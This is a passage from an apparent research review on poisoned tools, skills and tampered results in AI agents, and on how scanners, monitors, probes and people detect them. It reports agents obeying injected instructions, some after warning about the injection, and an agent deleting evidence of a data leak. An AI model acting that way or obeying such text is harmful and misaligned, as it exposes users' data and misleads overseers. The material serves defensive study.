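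Over 45 attack scenarios, 22.9% of completed runs counted as successful attacks. In 12.1% of those successes, the secret verifiably reached the attacker's computer. In most of the others, the agent made a harmful call, but the test setup sent nothing over the network. The choice of model made a very large difference:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
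| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Some of the newer models also told the user what they had found. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted 522 attacks and issued 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description, which would have given an overseer a reason to remove the server. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused explicitly in only 17 of the 453 runs in which it resisted. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, however, the model wrote a warning that identified the prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. Someone who skimmed one of those traces might see the warning and assume the agent had refused. The most susceptible models, including Nova Pro, complied and showed no sign of recognising the attack.

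The low rates for the newest models may not hold against new attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli drew on published techniques and used the same scenarios for every model, and they acknowledge that some models may have seen similar attacks in training. Their results are not directly comparable with those of MCPTox, because the two tests used different attacks and definitions of success.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares older and newer models on the same attacks, using tools that web pages offer to agents. Attacks that depended on the wording of a tool's description had average success rates of 0% to 59% across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two attacks on the protocol itself averaged 94% and 100%, almost the same as for older models. A model that reads descriptions more sceptically may therefore offer little protection against attacks that don't depend on persuasion.

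The client also affects how well an agent resists tampered tools. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) covers seven MCP clients and four poisoning attacks. Claude Desktop had strong guardrails, while Cursor was highly susceptible to several of the attacks. An organisation can't assume that a model that resists attacks in one product will be equally safe in another.

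A person who reads tool descriptions before installing a server could have understood many of the instructions that succeeded in these tests, if they knew the language. Shaikh and Montaruli classed 209 runs as Unicode encoding, a way of disguising text, and none succeeded. Instructions in Chinese or German that posed as compliance rules succeeded 66.0% of the time.

According to Wang and colleagues, an effective poisoned description states when to act, what to do and why the action is supposedly necessary. A reviewer can look for that combination, especially where the action involves somebody else's tool. A mention of another tool is weaker evidence of poisoning, because legitimate descriptions sometimes recommend one that suits the job better.

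### When the tool returns a false result

In the tests so far, the attacker gives the model an instruction. A tampered tool can also do harm by returning a false result, which leaves no instruction for the agent or the overseer to recognise. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tests this with agents that answer questions about tables of data. In the paper's example, a user asks which store had the highest revenue. The table shows Store B with $450,000, but the agent receives a result that attributes that amount to Store A. The amount is plausible and the tool reports no error.

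The researchers placed a program between the agent and its tools that ran the genuine tool and then altered the output before the agent saw it. Some alterations multiplied a figure or changed a ranking. Others swapped the labels of two groups, changed what a column meant or supplied an outdated data dictionary. The original tables stayed intact, so the agent could still find the right answer by looking at them again. Each agent did every task both with and without the tampering.

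Tao and Yin ran 118 tasks with a GPT model in three agent frameworks. Task success is the share of runs that end in a correct answer:

| Framework | Untampered results | Tampered results |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| smolagents | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| AutoGen | 0.92 | 0.66 |

The drop understates the danger of receiving a false result, because in 14% to 26% of the tampered runs the agent never called a tool whose output the program could alter.

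An agent may give a wrong answer even after trying to check it, so the researchers define blind compliance as giving the false answer without either pointing out a problem or gathering fresh evidence. On 34 numerical tasks, GPT-5.4-mini complied blindly in 52% to 79% of the runs in which it received a false result, depending on which of the three frameworks it used. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 17% to 26%. When an agent complied blindly, the overseer would have received a confident wrong answer, and the trace would have shown no further check of the data.

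The kind of error affected whether agents checked. Averaged over three models and three frameworks, they gathered new evidence after 67% of the outdated data dictionaries but only 21% of the swapped labels. A swapped label leaves every number unchanged, so checking whether the figures look reasonable won't expose it. In one case, the tool returned a correct value labeled with the wrong experimental group. One agent reread the rows and corrected the mistake, but another repeated it without rereading them.

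### Which checks helped

Tao and Yin next compared four ways of working on the same 118 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. They altered only the first suitable tool result, so any later call could return accurate data.

| Procedure | Correct after tampering | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| A second attempt from scratch, without seeing the first answer | 100% | 36 seconds |
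| A second attempt that checks the first answer against the source | 90% | 34 seconds |
| The same check, with a list of common errors given to both attempts | 97% | 40 seconds |

Starting again worked at least as well as asking for a check, possibly because an agent shown its earlier answer tends to stick to it. Scoring errors may also explain part of the gap. When people rescored a subset of 20 tasks, the score for the check without a list of errors rose from 80% to 100%, the same as for the fresh attempt.

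Recovery depended much more on whether the agent could obtain accurate data than on whether it started again or reviewed its earlier work. In a separate experiment with 24 tasks, the researchers ran each method twice per task and controlled what the agent saw on its second attempt. With accurate data, starting again succeeded in 48 of 48 runs and reviewing the earlier work succeeded in 47. When every relevant result was still false, each method failed in all 48 runs.

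Agents also accepted false answers after checking them. Tao and Yin found 101 such cases among 1,572 runs in which the tampering could recur. In 78 of the 101, every relevant follow-up check also returned false data. An overseer who sees that the agent "verified" a result therefore needs to know where the data for the check came from. Asking the agent to try again can correct a one-off fault, but a tool that is still compromised may return the same false answer.

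### Two problems for the overseer

Suppose the furniture shop's agent sends a customer the correct delivery date and also leaks the shop's customer list. The employee will find nothing wrong with the email, however carefully they read it. The evidence is in the other calls, any extra inputs, or network records. As with Microsoft's invoices, it helps to compare what the agent did with what the task required.

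If the employee asks which supplier caused the most late deliveries, a tampered tool could name the wrong one. A review of the agent's actions could find no fault, because the agent may have called the right tool with the right inputs and sent no data to an outsider. A plausible number of late deliveries is weak reassurance, since the tool may have attached it to the wrong supplier. The employee has to check the answer itself, preferably by opening the delivery records without using the suspect tool.

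Redirected email combines the two problems. The agent reports that it sent the message, but the intended customer never receives it. The customer's complaint could expose the attack if someone investigates it instead of just resending the email.

### Why attack success is not human detection

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. These tests had no overseer trying to catch the attacks, so the rate does not measure how many a person would notice. If 300 of 1,000 attacks succeed, an attentive person might notice all 300 or none of them. The overseer of a model with a low rate will have fewer successful attacks to catch, but those could be the hardest to notice.

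*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that came closer to measuring what users would notice. It was run by Gray Swan AI, which sells AI security services. Participants hid instructions in emails, files, web pages and other material that an agent would read. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

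Even these figures do not measure how often people missed an attack, because an automated judge decided whether the final answer looked clean. The judge did not assess whether a person could have found the attack in the log. Participants could also see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers often lack this information. Dziemian and colleagues argue that logs are too long and complex for users to inspect effectively, but the competition did not test this.

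Measuring human detection also requires harmless cases, so that researchers can count false alarms. All 1,348 cases in MCPTox are malicious, so a reviewer who called every case an attack would score perfectly. Tao and Yin included untampered runs, and two people labelled 200 of the recorded traces. Their judgments of task success agreed with the automatic scorer's 96% of the time. That figure shows how reliable the scorer is, but it doesn't measure how often an employee would notice that the agent had named the wrong store.

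## Studies of scanners, version checks and automated monitors

Most models in those tests gave no warning about a poisoned tool, so an overseer needs another source of alerts. Separate software can examine a component before installation, compare it with an earlier version, or monitor the agent while it works. A person usually has to decide what an alert means.

### What a scanner examines

A scanner searches a component for signs of harm before anyone installs it. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes and compares the three scanners whose results ClawHub displays. The team works for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

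The first scanner uses static analysis, which compares a skill's text and code with a list of suspicious patterns, such as commands that delete files. It doesn't run the skill and can't determine whether a command suits the skill's purpose. The second, VirusTotal, passes the files to about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. These are good at recognising known malware but may miss a harmful instruction written in plain English. NVIDIA's SkillSpector adds a language model, which compares a skill's stated purpose with the access it requests. None of the three fully observes what happens when an agent uses the skill.

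Even a correct alert can leave the main decision to a person. One skill copies the user's meeting notes to local files, using the login token from the user's desktop session. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the ClawHub registry judged it clean. Koc and colleagues think both results were right, because the score describes the access the user would grant. SkillSpector raised an alert for 32.7% of the skills ClawHub judged clean.

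### Detection and false alarms

Three studies from 2026 tested skill scanners on labelled samples. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested existing scanners and their own system on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind MCPTox, combined public collections into a set of 9,740 skills. They set aside three of the collections to test their trained detectors on unfamiliar skills.

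*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two annotators with experience in software security labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanner results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that warranted human review, a broader test than whether it was malicious. The resulting rates apply to the 276 skills from which the sample was drawn, not to the whole registry.

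| Test sample | Scanner and setting | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 malicious, 60 harmless | Cisco, any alert | 91% | 55% |
| Same | Cisco with a small language model | 85% | 67% |
| Same | YARA pattern rules | 91% | 82% |
| Same | Microsoft OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 33% | 28% |
| Same | The researchers' combined system | 85% | 8% |
| 839 malicious, 545 harmless | Cisco, serious alerts only | 2.5% | 1.1% |
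| Same | SkillSpector without its language model | 0% | 0.6% |
| Same | SkillFortify | 25% | 50% |
| Same | Classifier trained on word patterns | 96% | 62% |
| 276 ClawHub skills | ClawHub's language-model scanner | 61% | 19% |
| Same | ClawHub's static analysis | 22% | 5% |
| Same | VirusTotal | 25% | 15% |

The table lists detection rates of both 91% and 2.5% for Cisco's scanner. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as flagged if the scanner raised any alert. Wang and colleagues counted only alerts rated high or critical, and scanned only each skill's main instruction text. The studies also used different samples. A buyer who hears that a scanner "detects 91%" therefore needs to know the setting, the kind of skills tested and the false-alarm rate.

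The trained classifier's false-alarm rate depended on where the test skills came from. The rate was 9.4% on skills from the same collections as its training skills, but rose to 62.4% on unfamiliar collections because the classifier misclassified unfamiliar but harmless ways of writing a skill as malicious.

The number of alerts a scanner raises is a poor guide to whether a skill is malicious. OSS-Detect-Backdoor raised an average of 11.7 alerts per harmless skill and 6.3 per malicious one, and YARA also raised more alerts per harmless skill. A reviewer who checks the skills with the most alerts first could therefore spend a lot of time on harmless ones.

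Truong-Le and colleagues also measured which evidence helped their system. The system runs each skill in an isolated sandbox for up to five minutes and records network connections, file changes and program activity. Language models then use the evidence to classify the skill as malicious or harmless. With only the skill's content, the models caught 68% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. Adding the sandbox records raised detection to 79% and cut the false alarms to 5. Adding static findings as well raised detection to 85% without changing the number of false alarms. With static findings but no sandbox records, there were only 3 false alarms, but detection fell to 35%.

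These results suggest that watching what a skill does works better than reading it more closely. But they may overstate the system's accuracy, because the test skills came from the same collections that the researchers used to develop it. Most of the skills counted as harmless in the full collection came from a public list that the researchers hadn't checked for malware. A short sandbox run can also miss delayed behaviour, such as the Deadbugz server's change after three calls. The system can refer an unresolved case to a human analyst after three rounds of investigation, but it never did so in the test, so the study doesn't show whether an analyst would have corrected its 17 mistakes.

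The best published figures come from *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), by the developers of the scanner AI-Infra-Guard. The paper reports detection close to 100% with the strongest language models, on a benchmark the developers had released themselves.

A scanner can also flag a malicious skill for the wrong reason. *SkillSecurer* (2026) therefore checks whether the evidence a scanner reports concerns the planted instruction or an unrelated part of the skill. If the scanner points to a harmless download command, a reviewer may examine it, find nothing wrong and approve the skill with the planted instruction still in it.

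Malicious code in a local MCP server can take effect as soon as the server starts (*When MCP Servers Attack*, 2025), so the server needs checking before its first launch. There is less evidence on scanners for MCP servers than on scanners for skills. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses and checked 294 of the findings by hand. Of those, 56% were real, ranging from 93% for dependencies without a fixed version to 17% for code that might let an attacker run commands. Most of these weaknesses are probably honest mistakes, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the scanner would find a server built to do harm.

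### When scanners disagree

Scanners often disagree about which skills to flag. Koc and colleagues examined 67,453 skills on ClawHub and found that at least one of three scanners had flagged 35,600 of them. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner and just 468 skills by all three, so an overseer who went with the majority would dismiss most warnings. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was at most 0.082 for any pair of scanners. *Context Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern on skills.sh, where five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills and all five flagged only 33.

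The disagreement partly reflects what each scanner looks for. ClawHub's automated review judged 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them, static analysis 26 and SkillSpector 14, while 50 had no flag from any scanner. At most 34 could therefore have had flags from two or more scanners, so a rule requiring two scanners to agree would have missed at least 172. The comparison is limited because a language model made ClawHub's verdicts partly from the scanner results.

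Xiong and Zhang's human labels avoid that problem. After weighting their sample, they estimate that 24% of the skills with no flags from any of the three scanners still deserved one, so a clean result is weak reassurance. Feedback from other users seldom helps, since 78% of ClawHub listings had neither a star nor a comment. The labels from ClawHub's language-model scanner may not help either, because it marked 22,862 skills "suspicious" and only one "malicious", leaving users to judge almost every flagged skill themselves.

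### A skill that changed after review

A scanner examines a component at one moment, but the agent may use it weeks later. In June 2026 the security company AIR demonstrated this gap with a test skill that offered to design a web page for the user's brand. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that every skill scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill safe. The skill contained no malicious code, but it sent the agent to an outside web page for setup instructions, and AIR changed that page after the scans. The new instructions were deliberately harmless and collected only the user's email address.

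AIR says it promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement and that the skill then reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The only source for that number is AIR, which sells security products. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) checked what he could independently and found the proposal to add the skill to a public collection, the review of that proposal, and the skill's file, which was still available in September.

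The skill claimed to use a Google design tool, but its documentation link led to a lookalike domain. Hoppe argues that a person who didn't know the tool's real address had no chance of noticing. That seems too pessimistic, because a cautious reader could have looked up the address on Google's site, much as customers could have checked Postmark's documentation. A reader who went back to the skill after installation would have found nothing new, since its text stayed the same.

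### Pinned versions and Plugin4Shell

Pinning means installing one exact version of a component instead of whatever is latest. Software can check that version using a hash, a short code calculated from the files. In practice, any change to the files produces a different hash, so if the installed files have the same hash as the reviewed files, they are identical.

A matching hash doesn't show that the files are safe. A person still has to judge the first version and decide when to accept an update, which may fix a security fault or introduce an attack. Pinning also covers only the files included in the hash, so it wouldn't have stopped AIR from changing its web page.

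In September 2026 AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how coding agents handled pinned plugins (add-ons that can include skills and tools). *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes how it affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Marketplaces pinned each plugin to a reviewed version, and the agents requested that version but didn't verify that the code they received matched it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's source could supply different code, and the agent would still report a successful pinned installation.

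Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could have replaced an installed plugin without any action by the user. AIR reported the flaw in June. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents, while Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by the disclosure. Google retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it. Trent's account relies on AIR and mentions no real attack that used the flaw, but the two fixes support the claim that the flaw existed.

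An overseer who followed good advice by insisting on pinned versions would have seen a reassuring message and had no reason to doubt it. Someone would have had to work outside the agent, comparing the installed code with the reviewed version, to expose a substitution.

### Renewed approval and provenance

Under renewed approval, the client asks the user to approve a tool again when its description differs from the one they approved. The user then has to decide whether the change is ordinary maintenance or an attack.

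Kraishan estimated how often such changes occur. The official MCP registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, and 8,900 of them had published more than one version. Of those, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or network address. In 40.6%, the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed, which Kraishan calls silent drift. Kraishan doesn't report how many of the changes were malicious. Honest developers also rewrite descriptions and change hosting companies, so a user with several servers should expect alerts about harmless changes.

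About 370 servers, or 4.2% of those with several versions, had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Such a move could mean that a different party now receives the user's data, but the protocol doesn't notify installed clients of it. The registry also stores no tool definitions, so a client must keep its own copies to compare them.

A provenance record lists who built a component and from which source. The publisher signs the record with a secret key, and software checks the signature against the publisher's public key. This check could expose a lookalike such as postmark-mcp if the user knows which publisher to expect, but it may not help if the publisher's account has been hijacked.

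When Koc and colleagues described ClawHub's review process, ClawHub had proposed signing but not adopted it. Xiong and Zhang found that 99.8% of listings named an owner, but that doesn't show that anyone verified the owners or inspected the skills.

### Logs and a second model

While a component runs, network logs can record which addresses it contacts, and file logs can record what it opens or changes. A monitoring program compares this activity with a list of permitted actions or with the component's past behaviour. A person then has to decide whether an unfamiliar connection was part of the component's task.

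Noma Security argues that defenders can log an MCP call but not a skill's influence inside the model. According to Help Net Security, the company therefore recommends that organisations limit what agents can do, through narrow tools, human approval for irreversible actions, and credentials that expire.

The argument is strongest for finding the cause of an action. Detecting the action can be easier. If a skill sends passwords to a stranger, the network log may show the connection even if nobody can identify the sentence that caused it. The sandbox records in Truong-Le's study helped in this way.

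A second language model can read an agent's trace and compare the agent's actions with the user's request or a set of rules. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) measured how closely such a reviewer matches people. The evidence is indirect because the paper studies flaws in tests of agents, not compromised tools. Agreement with human graders was 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.50 for GPT-5.4, on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement. Repeated runs of the same model agreed more closely, at 0.74, so a model can be fairly consistent and still differ from people.

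The models generally flagged more possible violations than the human graders did. The two models' grades were closer to the human ones when the models agreed, which suggests sending traces where they disagree to a person first. Even when they agree, both models could miss an action that the trace they read didn't record.

### Probes inside the model

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers train the probe on activations recorded in many runs, with each run labeled by what the agent did. The probe then gives new activations a risk score. A person has to choose the score that triggers an alert and decide how to respond. The method requires access to the activations, which customers of a closed commercial model don't usually have.

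Two papers from late 2026 tested probes on tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel jobs. Both report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, tested whether a probe detects that an agent has read a malicious instruction or that the agent is about to obey it. In the main experiment, on a small Qwen model, Sinha first trained the probe on a mix of attacked and clean runs. The probe perfectly separated clean runs from attacked runs in which the agent behaved safely (AUROC 1.000), but scored only 0.629 at separating agents that obeyed from agents that resisted. An overseer who treated its alerts as evidence of harm would often have been wrong.

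Sinha then trained probes only on attacked runs, so that they had to learn the difference between obeying and resisting. The best probe scored 0.853 using only information from before the harmful call. A simple classifier that read the visible text scored 0.855, so access to the model's internals gave no advantage on this task. The probe was better at detecting exposure, scoring 1.000 against the text classifier's 0.908. Exposure alerts could still help an overseer find a poisoned component before any agent obeys it.

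Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on ordinary runs to predict incorrect tool calls, then tested them during attacks. Under tool poisoning, the probes scored between 0.64 and 0.73 across three models. They scored slightly lower without an attack, so they were weak even under normal conditions. A simpler measure, the model's uncertainty as it wrote the tool call, scored between 0.73 and 0.80 under the same attack, though the differences were not statistically significant.

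In another attack, which tried to override the system's instructions, the probe on one model fell to 0.43, worse than guessing, while the uncertainty measure scored 0.76, a significant difference. The models in both papers had 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to leading models. No probe could have detected the postmark-mcp copying, because it happened outside the model.

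### How many alerts are real

Suppose a company scans 10,000 components with a scanner that detects 90% of compromised components and raises false alarms on 5% of clean ones. No scanner in the table of skill tests did that well. The share of alerts that are correct still depends on how many of the components are compromised.

| Prevalence | Compromised | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
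|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.9%, Koi's first count on ClawHub | 1,190 | 1,071 | 119 | 441 | 71% |
| 0.3%, ClawHub's own malicious verdicts in May | 30 | 27 | 3 | 499 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 500 | 2% |

At the highest prevalence, the reader has to review about 1,500 alerts, most of which identify a real attack. The components that passed also need attention, because 119 of them are compromised. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, only one compromised component passes, but 500 of the roughly 509 alerts are false. Reviewing all the alerts at ten minutes each would take about 85 hours and reveal nine attacks.

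The reader can learn from this experience to dismiss alerts, because someone who dismissed every one would be right 98% of the time and might go weeks without discovering a mistake. People also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so the reader may not match even their detection rate in training. With Cisco's scanner set to count any alert, as in Truong-Le's test, about one alert in 600 would be real at this prevalence.

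A second check can reduce the number of alerts someone has to read. If the company ran the 509 alerts through a system with an 85% detection rate and an 8% false-alarm rate, like Truong-Le's, about 48 would remain, and 8 of them would be real. Together, the two checks would have missed 2 of the 10 compromised components. This assumes that the two systems' errors are independent. If the same harmless features trigger both systems, more false alarms will reach the reader. If the same kinds of attack get past both, the second check will discard fewer real alerts, because the first will already have missed those attacks.

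## Experiments on whether people notice a compromised agent

People may miss an attack on an agent whether or not a scanner alerts them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are You Sure?* by compromising agents before giving them to 303 people. Participants reported something unusual 8.6% of the time when they had seen only a general notice about risk, and 25.0% of the time when an alert interrupted their work.

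Li and colleagues call the threat agent-mediated deception, because the attacker manipulates the agent and the agent then misleads its user. They argue that people are less guarded than with phishing because they mostly want to know whether the agent has finished the job, whereas an unexpected email may make them wonder whether it is safe.

### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They removed 26 people who had rushed, used the wrong agent or given poor answers. Of the 303 who remained, about 89% had a university degree, 39% worked in IT or a related technical job, and just over half used language models every day. Unfamiliarity with AI is therefore unlikely to explain the low rates.

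Each participant did three of nine tasks on the HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory) platform. The tasks resembled office work and errands, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or picking a ride, and used realistic material, including a simulated inbox, CVs and a complete software project. In every task, the researchers had planted an attack that turned the agent against its user. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the attacks worked in 98.9% of trial runs. Shaikh and Montaruli found that some newer models warn the user about a poisoned tool, so people working with a current agent might see more signs of an attack.

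Participants learned about the attacks only afterwards, and a tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on the task as they normally would. The questionnaire then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and they could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Anyone who answered "yes" or "unsure" had to describe it.

In the questionnaire for the cover letter task, these questions come right before a statement that one of the letters contained manipulated content and a question about how serious that is. Anyone who read this before starting another task would have known what the study was about. Li and colleagues write that they asked about anomalies after all three tasks, but even then a participant could have learned of the first attack before answering questions about the second. This would tend to raise the reported rates, so the true rates may be even lower.

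The study has two main outcome measures. Participants counted as having "perceived" a risk if they answered "yes" or "unsure", and as having "identified" it if they also correctly described how the attack worked. Neither measure records what participants did about the risk, so someone who thought a price looked odd but booked the ride anyway would count as having perceived it.

### What the warnings changed

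The researchers compared three kinds of warning, and each participant was shown only one kind. Every group got a warning, but the static notice was close to no warning at all, since only 24% of the people who received it said they had seen it.

| Warning | What participants saw | Perceived a risk | IT professionals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | One message at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
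| Persistent reminder | An icon and a short warning with every response | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | A dialog after suspicious output, which they had to acknowledge | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

More people reported a problem when the warning was more prominent, but this doesn't establish that they became better at telling attacks from ordinary work. Every task contained an attack, so the study has no false-alarm rate. If people who saw the alert would also have answered "yes" or "unsure" after 25% of harmless tasks, then the alert made them more suspicious but no more accurate. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the reminder more than doubled the reporting rate even though it appeared with every response, suspicious or not.

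Correct identification is better evidence, because users can't describe an attack from a vague suspicion alone. Li and colleagues report this measure confusingly. They give 2.7% as the share of users who correctly identified an attack, but elsewhere they call it the perception rate under the static notice, which their main results put at 8.6%. The 2.7% is almost certainly the identification rate. The 17.2% they give for the interrupting alert in the same sentence is probably an identification rate too. If so, correct descriptions were about six times as common with the alert, which would be a substantial benefit unless the alert's wording gave the answer away.

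The group sizes are also inconsistent. The methods section describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results section lists groups of 183, 60 and 60. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. If people weren't assigned to these groups at random, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

The percentages probably count tasks, not people. No whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%, but 47 of the group's 549 tasks does. The other two rates match 36 of 180 tasks and 45 of 180 tasks. The total is 128 of 909 tasks, or 14.1%, which matches the paper's overall rate. Another comparison in the paper counts 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks. The paper's summary says that only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack, which therefore seems too low as a share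 of people, though not as a share of tasks.

The counts for the alert and the reminder differ by nine tasks out of 180. That gap could easily arise by chance, so it is weak evidence for ranking the alert above the reminder.

The interrupting alert also requires software that can detect suspicious output from the agent. HAT-Lab didn't need such software because the researchers had planted the attacks themselves. In real use, the alert would have to come from software like the scanners and monitors in the previous section, whose alerts are mostly false when compromised tools are rare. HAT-Lab's participants also did only three tasks, so they had little opportunity to learn to click the dialog away. Even under these favourable conditions, participants in the alert group reported nothing unusual in three quarters of their tasks.

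### A false fare and a lookalike package

Two of the nine tasks end in harm that a compromised tool or package could cause. In the first, TripAgent, the participant asked the agent to compare travel options. The researchers had poisoned the tool description for the attacker's ride service so that the agent added $10 to a rival's fare. The agent then recommended the attacker's service and gave a clear explanation based on the false price.

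Under the static notice, 7.9% of participants perceived a problem. Even with the interrupting alert, only 15% did. These percentages are consistent with 5 of 63 people and 3 of 20, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

TripAgent combines a poisoned description with a false result. The participant saw only a fare that, like Tao and Yin's tampered revenue figures, did not look wrong.

In the second task, CodeRepoAgent, the participant wanted to add a software package to a programming project. The researchers had planted a false developer guide among the documents the agent consulted, and the agent recommended a malicious package whose name resembled that of a genuine one. The task did not test tool poisoning, because the tampering was in the agent's reference material, but a person who followed the advice would have installed a lookalike package, much like the users who installed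 postmark-mcp.

None of the IT professionals who saw the static notice noticed a problem with the package, compared with 8.1% of the other participants. This clue was easier to check than a fare because the agent's answer included the package's name. Someone could have looked up the genuine package on its maker's website before accepting the recommendation.

Li and colleagues explain the uneven effect of the alert by the cost of verification, meaning the effort a person needs to find out whether a warning is right. Four tasks illustrate the idea:

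| Task | What the attack changed | Perceived, static notice | Perceived, alert | How a person could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | An odd spelling in the letter | 6.3% | 40% | Reread the letter |
| Web search | Invented citations | 9.8% | 50% | Open the cited pages |
| Ride comparison | A rival's fare | 7.9% | 15% | Find the fare elsewhere |
| Email | Personal data sent to the attacker, evidence then deleted | 9.3% | 15% | Look at records outside the mailbox |

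According to this explanation, an interruption makes people look again, but this helps only if they can quickly find what is wrong. When checking takes a lot of work, they guess instead. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't vary how much work checking took within a single task. The four tasks also differ in many other ways, and about 20 people saw the alert in each.

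In the last two rows, checking the agent's work may also have been impossible rather than just time-consuming. In the email task, the agent deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply, so a participant could have read the whole inbox without finding either. A person presumably needs accurate data to correct a false result, as the agents in Tao and Yin's tests did. An alert about a fare would be more useful if it included the fare from an independent source, since a general warning leaves the person with only the false number.

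Li and colleagues also describe an "awareness-action gap", in which people know that a task is risky but fail to act on that knowledge. They cite as evidence that participants rated the attack on a medical report as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet perceived it only 7.3% of the time. Going by the published questionnaire, however, participants gave this rating after reading about the manipulation, so it is poor evidence of what they were aware of while working.

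### Checking without finding the fault

HAT-Lab's main measures don't show whether people missed an attack because they never checked or because they checked the wrong thing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the checking itself in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent, including combining timetables and working out what each club member owed.

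In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a visible fault, which made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and change the code, try it on their own examples, and question the agent.

These were planted programming faults, with no attacker or compromised tool. They still resemble a tampered result in that the work looks finished and passes the available checks but is wrong. A real attacker could also choose the fault that people are least likely to look for.

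Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% for one fault to 75% for another, so the average is weak evidence of how people would do with a different set of faults.

In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a defect (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. People were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have separated good reviews from bad ones.

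Time spent on the task was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect after finding it, so the difference doesn't show how much a longer inspection would have improved their success.

Nor did people miss defects because they trusted the automatic checks and did nothing else. They made at least one further check in 65 of the 71 tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where these efforts failed:

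- In 23 tasks, the check was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 40 tasks, the participant tested something specific to the task.
- In 35 of those 40, the test produced evidence that could reveal the defect.
- In 30 of those 35, the participant recognised the defect, and in 26 they also fixed it.

The other two successes happened in different ways. The largest loss came from checks that were unlikely to reveal the fault, however carefully someone read the result. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could run the supplied example repeatedly and see nothing wrong, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the total should have been zero.

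An employee at the furniture shop would make the same mistake if she only asked the agent whether its delivery report was correct. She would do better to check for a specific error, such as a delay listed under the wrong supplier.

This study did include harmless cases, the 72 tasks with correct code. But Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants suspected that code or changed it unnecessarily, so the study gives no false-alarm rate either.

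### Does expertise help?

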